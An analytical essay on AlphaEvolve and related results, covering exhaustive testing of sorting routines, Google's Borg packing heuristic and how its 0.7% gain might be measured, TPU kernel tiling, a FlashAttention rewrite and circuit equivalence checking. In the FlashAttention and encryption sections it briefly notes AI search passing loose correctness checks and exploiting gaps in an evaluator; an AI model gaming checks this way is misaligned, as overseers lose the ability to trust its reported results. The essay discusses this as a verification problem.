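Bloch argues that being certain a program is correct would require testing all possible inputs, "but this is seldom feasible". Short sorting routines are an exception, even though three 64-bit integers can take 2^192 different combinations of values.

If a sorting routine only compares input values with each other and moves them, its behavior depends only on their order. For example, the lists (10, 30, 20) and (−5, 900, 7) both have the smallest value first, the largest second and the middle one last. The routine's first comparison uses the same two positions in both lists and gives the same result, so the routine makes the same moves, and this repeats for every later comparison. If it sorts the first list correctly, it must also sort the second correctly. One test therefore covers every input with the same order pattern, as long as the routine never compares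 a value with a fixed number or does arithmetic on it.

The tests must include ties. Consider this faulty routine for two elements:

```
if a < b:   low = a, high = b
if a > b:   low = b, high = a
```

The code sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) correctly. For (5, 5), neither line applies, so `low` and `high` keep whatever they held before. Tests that use only pairs of different numbers would miss this.

To count the patterns, choose which k of the n elements share the smallest value, and then arrange the rest:

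F(n) = C(n,1) F(n−1) + C(n,2) F(n−2) + … + C(n,n) F(0), with F(0) = 1,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. For one element F is 1, and for two it is 3. For three elements, this gives 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 13. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) uses the same 13 patterns to time three-element sorts. For four elements there are 75 patterns, and for five there are 541.

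A computer can run all of these tests in far less than a second. A tester also has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input, which LLVM's tests did not do before the review of AlphaDev's patch. With that check, the tests prove the routine correct for all valid inputs, so further use adds no evidence about its logic.

#### What the tests leave out

The tests run one compiled copy of the routine. Compilers often build a short routine directly into the program that calls it, so different programs may contain different machine instructions for it. Different compiler versions and processors add more variation. A compiler bug could break one copy while the tested copy still works. Years of wide use cover combinations of compilers, settings and chips that no single project could test.

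Floating-point numbers include the value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any ordering comparison with NaN is false. Suppose an insertion sort receives (3, NaN, 1). NaN is not less than 3 and 1 is not less than NaN, so neither moves. The output has 3 before 1, but it passes a test that only compares neighbours. Kutenin notes that sorting a list containing NaN is formally undefined behaviour in C++, so the standard places no requirements on what the program does.

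Adding NaN to the tests would be easy. Each element is either NaN or part of an order pattern, which exactly doubles the number of tests, to 26, 150 and 1,082. Deciding the right output is harder, because C++'s ordinary comparison doesn't define where NaN belongs in the order. A tester could still check that the routine hasn't lost or duplicated any elements.

The tests also don't cover invalid comparators. An inconsistent comparator can give answers that match none of the order patterns. This is a minor concern for AlphaDev's routines because they are limited to simple comparators.

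#### Where the method stops scaling

The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of elements:

| Elements | Orders of different values | Patterns including ties | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 541 | under a microsecond |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | half a millisecond |
| 12 | 479 million | 28 billion | 28 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 230 trillion | 2.7 days |
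| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 85,000 years |

According to *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, deep learning has found better implementations of some sorting networks with up to 8 inputs. Networks of that size are easy to test completely.

Pure sorting networks are even easier to check. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of n zeros and ones also sorts every other list of the same length, so checking it takes 2^n tests, or about a million for 20 elements. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) showed that writing out the steps of a library's small sorts without the loop conditions gives code equivalent to such a network. libc++'s four-element routine is a sorting network, so 16 tests are enough. The principle doesn't directly cover the three- and five-element routines,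 because AlphaDev's swap move is not an ordinary compare-and-swap, but their 13 and 541 patterns are few enough to test in full.

Searching through all possible programs is much harder than checking one. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) developed a search that lists all the correct sorting programs for very short arrays. They also established the minimum length of a program for four elements. For longer arrays, they had to sample the possible programs. None of the existing techniques they compared it with could produce a program for more than three elements.

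A complete library sort accepts lists of any length, so no finite set of order patterns covers it. A proof must instead show that every pass through a loop preserves some condition, whatever the length of the list. The KeY project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017) reports such a proof for the implementation of Java's other main sorting algorithm, but also reports that a condition written in the source code to explain one of its loops was false. Such proofs take a lot of work. The one for TimSort needed more than two million inference steps, thousands of them done by hand.

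Testing every order pattern also can't verify routines that do arithmetic, however short they are. AlphaDev's decoder for variable-length integers, for example, can receive up to ten bytes, which have 2^80 possible values, but its evaluator has only 80 inputs. A formal proof could cover the rest, much as chip designers prove that two circuits are equivalent. Without a proof, wide use would be much more important evidence for the decoder than for a five-element sort.

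## The Borg scheduling heuristic and the measurement of fleet-wide gains

Exhaustive tests can settle whether a short sorting routine is correct, but the open question for a job-scheduling rule is how much capacity it saves. Google reports that AlphaEvolve's rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Anyone can work out what the rule does, since it is public and only seven lines long, but outsiders have only Google's figure for the savings because the measurement behind it is not public.

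### How a scheduler strands capacity

Borg is Google's system for managing clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reported that Borg ran hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Every job comes with a request for processor cores (CPUs) and memory, and Borg scores only the machines that can meet it.

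Suppose a machine has 16 CPUs and 64 GB of memory, and eight jobs arrive that each need 2 CPUs and 4 GB. They take all the CPUs and half the memory. The other 32 GB is stranded, meaning that no job can use it, because every job also needs a CPU. If four of the jobs had needed 12 GB instead, the eight would have filled the machine exactly. A scheduler can therefore save capacity by mixing jobs of different shapes, but it has to place each job without knowing which ones will arrive next.

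Google's engineers had worked on this problem for years before AlphaEvolve. *[Paper Notes] Google Borg (Predecessor of Kubernetes)*, a blogger's summary of the 2015 paper, describes two older approaches. One spreads jobs across machines, which leaves every machine some room for sudden demand but splits the free capacity into small pieces. The other, best fit, fills each machine as tightly as possible, which keeps whole machines free but causes trouble when a job needs more than its owner requested. Borg's engineers settled on a mixture that packed about 5% better than best fit, according to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2017), a blog summary that shares the paper's title.

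*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a later rule for virtual machines, the rented slices of a computer that cloud customers use. The rule is designed to leave free space in shapes that match the requests Google expects. AlphaEvolve's search started from the rule then in production, so its baseline was probably strong. A gain below 1% over it is easier to believe than a gain of 20%.

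### Scoring two machines

The function that Novikov and colleagues published uses only two kinds of resource. In shorter notation, it is:

```
c = CPUs the job needs / CPUs free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Suppose Borg must place a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory on one of two machines. Machine A has 4 CPUs and 8 GB free, and machine B has 4 CPUs and 16 GB free.

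- For A, c = 2/4 = 0.5 and m = 4/8 = 0.5, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3.
- For B, c = 2/4 = 0.5 and m = 4/16 = 0.25, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 2) = −3.25.

Machine A has the higher score, so the job goes there. That leaves A with 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, exactly enough for another job of the same kind. On machine B, the job would have left 2 CPUs and 12 GB, and a second such job would have stranded 8 GB by using the last CPUs.

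The difference comes from the last two terms, m/c + c/m, whose sum has its minimum value of 2 when c and m are equal. The sum grows as the job's ratio of CPU to memory moves away from the ratio free on the machine. The function therefore gives higher scores to machines whose free capacity has the same proportions as the job.

The first two terms have a less obvious effect, which shows up when the same job is scored on two more machines:

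| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB (B) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 |
| 2 CPUs, 4 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The emptiest machine has the highest score, and the machine that the job would fill completely has the lowest. That is odd for a packing rule, since filling a machine completely strands nothing. Leaving room for sudden demand may explain it. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but they don't explain why it works. In the printed code, c and m are the shares that the job takes, yet they are named "residuals", which usually means what is left over. If they were the leftover shares, A would still score higher than B, but it would also score higher than the larger machine, and the rule would pack tightly. An outsider can't tell from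 the 0.7% which version would save more.

The printed code would also divide by zero for a job that requested no CPU or no memory. Borg may never pass such a job to the function, or the production version may handle it separately.

Ling and colleagues explain how Borg combines the packing score with its other objectives when it schedules virtual machines. The scheduler compares machines on one criterion at a time and moves to the next only to break ties. Packing comes near the end, after goals such as spreading copies of a service across equipment that fails independently. If AlphaEvolve's rule has a similar position, which Google hasn't confirmed, it affects the choice only among machines that are tied on every earlier criterion. That would limit both the harm it could do and the capacity it could save.

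### From the simulator to the whole fleet

After the search found its best function in a simulator that used snapshots of past workloads and capacity, Google's engineers tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It did better than the rule in production, and they rolled it out to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment "confirmed the simulator results" and that the function recovered an average of 0.7% of fleet-wide computing resources that would otherwise be stranded.

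Replaying recorded jobs can test a packing rule fairly well, because whether a job fits on a machine depends mostly on its resource requests and the machine's free capacity. A replay is less reliable for effects missing from the recording. Because the list of jobs is fixed, it leaves out the extra work users submit when more capacity is free. It also doesn't show how fast a job would have run on a different machine alongside different jobs.

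Google has at least one very detailed simulator of Borg. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a "digital twin" that rebuilds real clusters from saved checkpoints, runs the scheduling algorithm on them, and calculates how much useful work the machines do per unit of computing capacity. Each result takes between 1 and 18 hours, and adding computers doesn't shorten this because the steps have to run in order. A hundred successive rounds of evolution would therefore take at least four days at 1 hour per round, or 75 days at 18 hours. AlphaEvolve's search may have used a faster, rougher simulator, but Novikov and colleagues don't identify the simulator or state which quantity it scored.

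The best published check on a Google scheduling simulator comes from the LAVA work. Ling and colleagues replayed recorded requests through the production scheduling code, and average CPU utilisation came within 1.59% of the real cluster's over the same period. That error is more than twice AlphaEvolve's reported gain of 0.7%, but a gain that small could still be detectable, because any error that is the same under the old and new scheduling rules cancels when engineers subtract one result from the other. Only errors that differ between the rules matter, and comparing the simulator with production under the old rule can't reveal those.

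### Why Google chose readable code over a learned policy

Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's function performed better than deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which placements work well, but they give no figures. They also call readability, predictability and ease of deployment essential in a system on which so much else depends.

The heuristic is seven lines of code, so an engineer who wonders why a job went to machine A can redo the calculation by hand. The function returns the same score for the same job and machine every time, and anyone can look for inputs that break it, such as a request for no CPU. A neural network could also give the same answer every time, but nobody could tell from its weights how it would treat an unusual job.

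Google's researchers started the LAVA project, which added a learned component to the same scheduler, in 2020. They had quick results in simulation, but the system went into production only in early 2024, and most of the time went into deployment. The model predicts how long a virtual machine will keep running. It had to be explainable before Google would accept it in production, so the team used decision trees, which split the data by a series of simple questions, though the final model has 2,000 trees with up to 32 nodes each.

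Companies often run models like this one on separate servers, but at Google those servers would themselves run on Borg. If they failed, Borg could lose the predictions it needed to restart them. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, explain that the team therefore compiled the model into the scheduler, so it goes through the usual staged rollout with each scheduler release. A short function needs no such arrangement because it is already ordinary code.

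These are good reasons to expect fewer accidents from AlphaEvolve's rule, but they don't show how much it saves. An engineer who can read a function in a minute still can't tell from reading it whether it performs better or worse than the old one.

### How an operator can measure a gain

An operator that has switched to a new scheduling rule can't observe how much capacity the old one would have stranded in the same period. Any measurement of the gain therefore depends on an estimate of that amount.

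Stranding also has to be estimated, since free capacity is stranded only if nothing will fit into it. Google's cloud engineers do this with what Ling and colleagues call inflation simulations. They take the real state of a cluster, add simulated requests from a representative mix until no more fit, and count the capacity that remains. The estimate depends on the mix. Suppose one machine has 4 CPUs and 4 GB free, and another has 2 CPUs and 8 GB. With test jobs of 2 CPUs and 4 GB, each machine takes one job, and 2 CPUs and 4 GB are stranded. With test jobs of 1 CPU and 1 GB, the machines take six jobs in total, and only 6 GB is stranded. A stranding figure reported from production can therefore depend considerably on simulation.

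#### Randomised groups

The most convincing way to estimate how the fleet would have performed under the old rule is to randomly assign groups of machines to the old rule or the new one and compare them over the same weeks. Random assignment makes the two sets of machines alike on average, and comparing them over the same period means both go through the same holidays, product launches and hardware changes.

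The groups have to be large because jobs in one cluster compete for the same machines, so a million jobs there aren't a million independent tests. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026), a paper on platforms for running AI agents, makes the same point about requests that share queues and schedulers. It proposes the cluster-period as the unit, meaning one isolated group of machines under one setting for a fixed time.

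With such large units, a small gain is hard to detect. Suppose the share of stranded capacity varies between groups with a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points, and the true gain δ is 0.7 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for the number of groups in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.49 = 128.

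The operator would need 256 groups in total. The standard error would still be 0.25 points, so a measured gain of 0.7 points would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.2. To detect a gain half as large, the operator would need four times as many groups.

An operator can reduce the number of groups needed by using each group's own history. Some clusters consistently strand more resources than others, so their earlier levels predict much of the variation. If the correlation between earlier and later levels is 0.9, adjusting for the earlier level removes 81% of the variance, and about 25 groups per arm are enough. The operator could also switch each group between the rules several times in random order, so that every group is compared with itself.

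When an experiment switches scheduling rules, jobs that the old rule placed are still running when the new rule takes over. According to Worah and Maas, virtual machines that run for more than 30 days are a negligible fraction by number but use 18% of resources. If an experiment switched rules every two weeks, each period would include many placements from the one before. The cluster-period design balances the order of the settings and estimates this carry-over explicitly, but for a scheduler the periods may need to last months.

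#### Interference between groups

A randomised comparison can also mislead if the two arms affect each other. Suppose each half of a 200-machine pool would have 10 empty machines under the old rule. One half then switches to a rule that gives awkward jobs low scores, and those jobs end up in the other half. The first half now has 12 empty machines and the second has 8. The measured gain is 4 percentage points, though the pool still has 20 empty machines.

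Statisticians have methods for detecting interference between units. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) proposes randomising single units in one part of the population and, at the same time, whole clusters of connected units in the other. If the units don't affect each other, both parts should give about the same estimate. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) uses data from a test that gradually covers more of the population, with an example from LinkedIn. A staged rollout is a test of this kind, so an operator that records the comparison at each stage can check for interference with little extra work.

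Randomising whole clusters avoids most interference if jobs can't move between them, but some remains if users can choose where to submit work.

#### Before and after

An operator can also deploy the rule across the whole fleet at once and compare the results with the months before, but the workload changes too. If a large memory-hungry service moved to other machines in the same month as the rollout, stranding could fall by more than 0.7 points even if the rule had no effect.

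Better versions of this method predict what would have happened without the change. Ling and colleagues used CausalImpact, which fits a statistical model to the period before the change, projects it forward, and estimates the effect as the gap between projection and measurement, with an uncertainty interval. The projection is reliable only if the old patterns would have continued, which is hard to check in a cluster that keeps gaining and losing machines.

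Once a new rule runs across the whole fleet, the operator has no comparison group unless it keeps a few clusters on the old rule. It could instead replay current snapshots under both rules, but the later measurement would share the simulator's errors. Novikov and colleagues claim that the gain is continuous, so they must have used one of these methods or something similar, but they don't say which.

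#### Guard metrics

A rule that recovers capacity might make something else worse, so operators watch guard metrics, measurements that shouldn't deteriorate while the main one improves. For a scheduler, an obvious choice is the delay between a job's submission and its start. According to the blogger's notes on the 2015 paper, the median delay was 25 seconds, and installing software packages took 80% of that. Borg shortens the delay by preferring machines that already have the packages, so a packing rule that overrode this preference would make jobs start later.

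Tighter packing could also increase evictions, in which Borg kills lower-priority jobs on a machine that runs short of resources and puts them back in the queue to restart. The LAVA team also tracked how long each scheduling pass took, how much CPU and memory the model used, and how often the new score decided a placement. The added monitoring helped with debugging, and in an early deployment the team found that the scheduler was calling the model incorrectly.

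### What Google published about lifetime-aware placement

Google's lifetime-aware placement work is the closest comparison for AlphaEvolve's rule, because it changed how the same scheduler packs machines, and its papers describe production tests. People designed its placement rules, so it isn't an AI-discovered algorithm, although a machine-learning model predicts the lifetimes the rules use.

NILAS, the algorithm in production, tries to put virtual machines that will finish at about the same time on the same host (physical machine), so that the host becomes empty sooner. Google can use an empty host for a very large customer request, install updates on it without disturbing anyone, or put it into low-power mode. NILAS predicts each virtual machine's remaining lifetime again whenever it scores a host, because the first prediction is often wrong. In one example, a new virtual machine has an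 expected lifetime of 0.2 days, but one that has already run for a day is expected to run for another four.

Ling and colleagues tested NILAS in waves before the full rollout. In three pools, they split the hosts in half and ran it on one half. In two others, they switched the entire pool and used CausalImpact to estimate the effect.

| Pilot pool | Method | Change in empty hosts (percentage points) |
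|---|---|---|
| C2, wave 1 | Split hosts | +2.3 (p = 0.01) |
| C2, wave 2, first pool | Split hosts | +2.7 (p < 0.01) |
| C2, wave 2, second pool | Split hosts | +9.2 (p < 0.01) |
| C2, wave 3 | Whole pool, before and after | +4.9 (95% interval 0.54 to 9.2) |
| E2, wave 1 | Whole pool, before and after | +6.1 (95% interval 1.9 to 10.0) |

Google's C2 cloud product gives each customer a fixed slice of the host, while its E2 product shares unused capacity between customers, which makes packing harder.

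The team tested whole pools to check whether interference from splitting the hosts had distorted the results, and to measure stranding, which its production tools could measure accurately only for a complete pool. In the C2 pool, CPU stranding fell by 3% (95% interval 0.49% to 5.5%) and memory stranding by 2% (0.23% to 3.8%).

These could be percentage points of capacity or percentages of the stranded amount. If 10% of CPUs were stranded, a fall of 3 points would free 3% of the pool, but a relative fall of 3% would free only 0.3%. Percentage points seem more likely, because the preceding sentence equates one point of stranding with 1% of capacity. On that reading, AlphaEvolve's gain would be hard to detect in a single pool, because the interval implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, nearly twice the 0.7-point gain. If other pools were equally noisy and independent, an operator would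 need to average about 26 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

Ling and colleagues say their pilot table shows their statistically significant improvements, so pools with weaker results may be missing. They list results for only two of the four whole-pool experiments they mention, and they omit absolute levels as commercially sensitive. The gain in empty hosts ranged from 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points across pools, and they found no single factor that explained similar differences in their simulations.

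In simulations of 24 C2 pools, NILAS raised the share of empty hosts by an average of 6.1 points. The fleet-wide rollout for one product, probably also C2, raised it by 4 points. Ling and colleagues write that the rollout "confirmed" their simulation numbers. The two figures cover different pools and periods, so they needn't match, and a gain of 4 points is still large. The AlphaEvolve white paper also uses the word "confirmed", but it doesn't give the simulator's prediction, so nobody outside Google can tell whether there was a similar gap.

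Only NILAS has production results. The project's other two algorithms, LAVA itself and a method for ordering the moves when engineers clear a host, have been tested only in simulation. Worah and Maas expect LAVA to improve on NILAS by about 0.4 points.

### What Google has not published about the 0.7%

The 0.7% figure was introduced in two texts from May 2025. The white paper describes it as a share of "fleet-wide compute resources", and Novikov and colleagues' shorter announcement describes it as a share of worldwide compute resources. Both leave out several things a reader would need to judge the number.

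- **Design.** Google hasn't published whether it compared randomised groups, looked at the fleet before and after, or replayed snapshots under both rules. It also hasn't given the number of clusters or the dates.
- **Uncertainty.** The figure has no interval. An average of 0.7% could come with a range of 0.6% to 0.8% or of 0.2% to 1.2%, and these would mean different things to a company deciding whether to copy the approach.
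- **Variation.** An average could hide clusters where the new rule was worse than the old one.
- **The meaning of "recovered".** Capacity can count as recovered when a simulated job would fit into it, when a real job runs in it, or when the company buys fewer machines. Freed capacity in a half-empty cluster has little value that day. The announcement explains only that "more tasks can be completed on the same computational footprint".
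- **The total.** The scoring function covers CPU and memory only. It isn't clear whether the 0.7% is a share of ordinary servers or also of machines with accelerator chips, and how Google combined CPU and memory into one number.
- **Effects on jobs.** Neither text reports start delays, evictions or running speed.

The way people request resources also complicates the meaning of "recovered". *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) cites research in which users requested more than they needed in over 90% of cases, and in some of those cases up to 98% of the request went to waste. A packing rule works with the requests, so it can free space for another job while the existing jobs leave much of their share idle. Having 0.7% more capacity to assign is therefore not the same as getting 0.7% more work done.

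Google's later publications don't fill these gaps. The product announcement *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeats the 0.7% figure and refers readers to the original paper. Novikov and colleagues' review of May 2026 doesn't mention Borg or the figure. It lists newer results, including a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, also without intervals or a description of the measurement. Ling and colleagues give much more detail, but about a different change to the scheduler.

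The missing details also make it impossible to tell how long the gain will last. Ling and colleagues found that their lifetime model needs retraining about once a month to stay accurate, because new workloads arrive and old ones change. AlphaEvolve's function has no model to retrain, but the search selected it for the mix of jobs in the snapshots. If that mix shifts towards memory-heavy work, the saving could shrink or grow.

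### The operator's reasons to measure correctly

There is still good reason to trust the 0.7% figure, because Google loses money if the rule wastes capacity. For an operator that spends $10 billion a year on servers, a 0.7% gain would be worth about $70 million a year, many times the cost of a careful experiment. If capacity planners bought fewer machines because of a gain that wasn't real, clusters would run short and other teams would complain. Few outside researchers could afford to run the test.

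Google also had the data and staff to measure the gains. In the LAVA pilots, its engineers ran randomised and before-and-after tests on the same scheduler at about the same time, so Google probably tested the fleet-wide rule with similar care.

This argument better supports the conclusion that a rule helps than any estimate of how much it helps. An operator has to know whether a rule helps or hurts, since a harmful rule would keep costing it money. It has less reason to know whether the gain is 0.5% or 0.9%, because it would adopt the rule either way. AlphaEvolve's rule was also unusually easy to adopt. It had already done better in simulation, it needed no servers or training, and engineers could reverse it easily. A modest expected gain and no visible harm are enough to justify rolling out such a change. NILAS took years of engineering, so its team had more reason to measure the benefit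 precisely and support the estimate with intervals.

Google has even less incentive to get the published figure right, because its capacity planners would use internal estimates, which may well be more detailed. Its financial stake is therefore a good reason to believe that the rule saves capacity, but a much weaker reason to believe the exact figure.

Google could strengthen the claim without revealing how many machines it owns. Ling and colleagues published p-values, intervals and results by pool while keeping the absolute numbers secret. Publishing the same statistics for AlphaEvolve's rule would show whether 0.7% is a precise measurement or the middle of a wide range.

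## Faster training kernels and redesigned circuits

A kernel's speedup is easier to measure than a scheduling rule's effect, because an engineer can time the old and new kernels on the same chip with the same input, without estimating what a whole fleet would otherwise have done. But a kernel is only part of a program, so a large gain in the kernel may be a small gain overall. Kernels and the circuits in Google's chips must also give correct answers, and an error in a chip's circuits would be permanent.

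### Tiling a matrix multiplication

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), accelerator chips it designs. A TPU's fast memory is too small for the largest matrices, so a kernel divides them into blocks called tiles, loads a few at a time, multiplies them and adds up the results. If the tiles are too large, they don't fit in the fast memory, and if they are too small, the chip spends much of its time moving data and part of its matrix unit may sit idle.

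According to Novikov and colleagues, the best tile size depends on the shapes the matrix unit handles well, the memory that neighbouring operations need, any extra operations fused into the kernel, and low-level details of the compiler. Engineers could either run an automatic search for every matrix shape, which interrupted research whenever a shape changed, or spend months writing a heuristic that picks a good tile size for any shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a better heuristic.

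The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs over a range of matrix shapes, which avoided the omissions possible in a simulator. The winner also had to work on shapes not used in the search. On average, it made the kernel 23% faster than the experts' heuristic did, and Google put it into production. Novikov and colleagues don't specify whether they timed the kernel alone or inside a training program, which could matter because neighbouring operations affect the best tile size. They published the Borg function but not this one, so outsiders can't time it.

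#### Why the answer stays the same

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. If A has N columns and B has N rows, the entry in row i and column j of the product is

C[i,j] = A[i,1]·B[1,j] + A[i,2]·B[2,j] + … + A[i,N]·B[N,j].

Tiling changes only which terms the chip adds first. For example, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (5, 6, 7, 8) gives 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. With tiles of two, the chip computes 5 + 12 = 17 and 21 + 32 = 53, then adds them to get 70. A bad candidate tiling could therefore waste time or run out of memory, but it could not change the product.

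This argument holds exactly for ordinary arithmetic but only approximately on a chip, which rounds every result. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to −100,000,000 gives −100,000,000. The sum (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is therefore 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0. In practice, the differences are usually tiny and normally don't harm training. But a new tile size may change the last digits of a result, so a test that requires identical output could reject a good kernel.

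### From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time

Novikov and colleagues report that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures fit together through Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. It states that speeding up one part of a program saves time only in that part. Suppose the kernel takes a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast. If the old training time is 1, then

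new time = (1 − p) + p/s,

and the saving is p × (1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01,

p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053.

The kernel therefore took about 5.3% of the training time. In a 100-day run, it would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it. If "23% speed-up" means 23% less time, as some people use the term, the kernel's share of training time was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%.

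Both estimates are rough. If the 1% was rounded from a figure between 0.5% and 1.5%, the first estimate could be anything from 2.7% to 8%. The 23% is an average across kernels, and Google hasn't explained whether it weighted the average toward the shapes that take the most time. Suppose one shape takes 90% of the kernel's time and gets 10% faster, while another takes the remaining 10% and gets 36% faster. The plain average is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 11%, so the kernel would have to take up about 9% of training time to save 1% overall.

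It also isn't clear whether Google measured the 1% or calculated it. Novikov and colleagues call it a "corresponding" reduction, which could mean they multiplied the kernel's saving by the kernel's share of the training time. If so, production use adds no evidence about the size of the saving beyond the kernel timings. A calculated figure could be too high, because chips sometimes do several things at once, and a faster kernel saves no time if the chip would still be waiting for data.

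*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes the same limit in computing on encrypted data. The team first used AlphaEvolve to evolve single operations, such as polynomial multiplication, but the complete computation didn't get faster. They had more success when they gave the search a larger part of the program and scored candidates on the time for a full bootstrap, the step that lets computation on encrypted bits continue. That time fell from 10 to 4 milliseconds.

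### Gemini and its own training

Gemini models proposed the new tiling heuristic, and Gemini's training now uses it. Novikov and colleagues present this as Gemini optimising its own training process, and some readers will see the start of a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. But even a kernel that took no time would have shortened the training run by only about 5%. If every part of training became 1.23 times as fast, the run would still take 81% as long as before.

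For a loop to accelerate, each improvement would also have to make the next one easier to find. Shortening a training run by 1% does little for the next search. Google would need about eleven separate 1% savings to cut training time by a tenth, and engineers have presumably already looked hard at the kernels that take the most time.

The saving is still worthwhile. The encryption team's search ran on 100 TPUs for up to 24 hours, or at most 2,400 chip-hours. A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips for 100 days would take 24 million chip-hours, so saving 1% would free enough compute for a hundred such searches. Google hasn't published how much compute the Gemini search used, but it was probably small by comparison.

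The savings in engineers' time may matter more for the pace of AI development than the 1% reduction in training time. Novikov and colleagues' white paper reports that AlphaEvolve cut the work from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days of automated experiments. Their accompanying announcement gives "weeks" instead of months. Both compare engineers' time with machine time, and leave out the hours engineers spent collecting the matrix shapes, building the evaluator and checking the result. No one has published how long that took. The kernel is good evidence that AI can take over the search for a better heuristic once people have defined the problem and a way to score it, but it doesn't show how much of AI research consists of such problems.

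### Checking the FlashAttention rewrite

Attention is the step in which a language model works out how relevant each part of a text is to every other part, and FlashAttention is a widely used way to compute it with less data movement. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that the compiler generates from Google's FlashAttention kernel, rather than the kernel's source code. People rarely edit this intermediate code because its format is meant for debugging. The team targeted one configuration of one model that answers users' requests on GPUs. The search made the kernel 32% faster and the code before and after it 15% faster. If those two parts make up the whole module, it became between 15% and 32% faster overall.

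Neither 2025 text reports that this version went into use. Novikov and colleagues describe adding such optimisations to compilers as a possibility, and the announcement mentions future savings. A change to compiler output is also hard to make permanent, because the compiler regenerates that output whenever the model, the chip or the compiler changes. The 32% is therefore a test result, although from a configuration that matters to Google.

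The team compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, but this couldn't establish that the new code was correct. Such a check normally has to allow small rounding differences, and a loose allowance can let a wrong kernel pass, as happened on some KernelBench tasks in Sakana's experiments. Random inputs can also miss rare faults. The claim that the final version is correct for all possible inputs therefore rests on a review by human experts, whose argument Google hasn't published.

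Some fast rewrites are correct only for certain inputs. In the encryption work, the largest gain came from removing a conversion of numbers to 8-bit integers. The values run from 0 to 255, and the 16-bit format the chip was already using represents them all exactly. It can't represent 257, so the edit could give wrong answers if someone reused the code with larger values. A reviewer has to know where the inputs come from to see that the edit is safe.

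The encryption team also found that its tests did not cover every value of a small lookup table, and had to extend the evaluator to check them all so that the search couldn't exploit the gap. A person still reviews the winning program before merging it. A tool that proved the new code equivalent to the old would reduce that work, but the team calls building one an unsolved research problem, though such tools are routine for many digital circuits.

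### A circuit that cannot be rolled back

If a kernel is wrong, engineers can switch back to the old one, often within hours. A mistake in a chip's arithmetic lasts as long as the chip is in use, and software can at best avoid the faulty part. Designers therefore have to prove that a new circuit gives the same results as the old one before the chip is made, rather than rely on a staged rollout.

AlphaEvolve was used to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix unit without changing what the circuit computes. Engineers describe such circuits in Verilog, a hardware language, and synthesis tools turn the description into logic gates. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct.

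It can be hard to tell whether a circuit needs a particular bit. For example, a circuit that multiplies two signed 8-bit numbers, each between −128 and 127, needs a 16-bit result for only one of the 65,536 possible pairs. Every other product fits in 15 bits, which can hold values from −16,384 to 16,383. The exception is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384, which would be stored as −16,384 in 15 bits. A circuit without the sixteenth bit would pass a test of 1,000 random pairs about 98% of the time.

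A computer can easily test all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, but it can't test every possible input to a circuit that adds up many products. Eight 8-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

#### Equivalence checking

Chip designers deal with this through equivalence checking. In its simplest form, a tool connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and builds a logical formula that can be satisfied only if some input makes their outputs differ. A solver then either finds such an input or proves that none exists. It rules out large groups of inputs at once by reasoning about the gates, much as a person can see that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding every pair. For the 15-bit multiplier, the solver would return −128 and −128 as a counterexample.

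Multipliers are hard for these solvers, so designers often divide the circuit into pieces or guide the proof by hand. The proof also depends on the conditions that the designers give the tool. If the rest of the chip never sends −128 to the multiplier, the sixteenth bit is unnecessary, and the designers can tell the tool to ignore that value. The new circuit is then safe only if no program that ever runs on the chip causes −128 to be sent to the multiplier.

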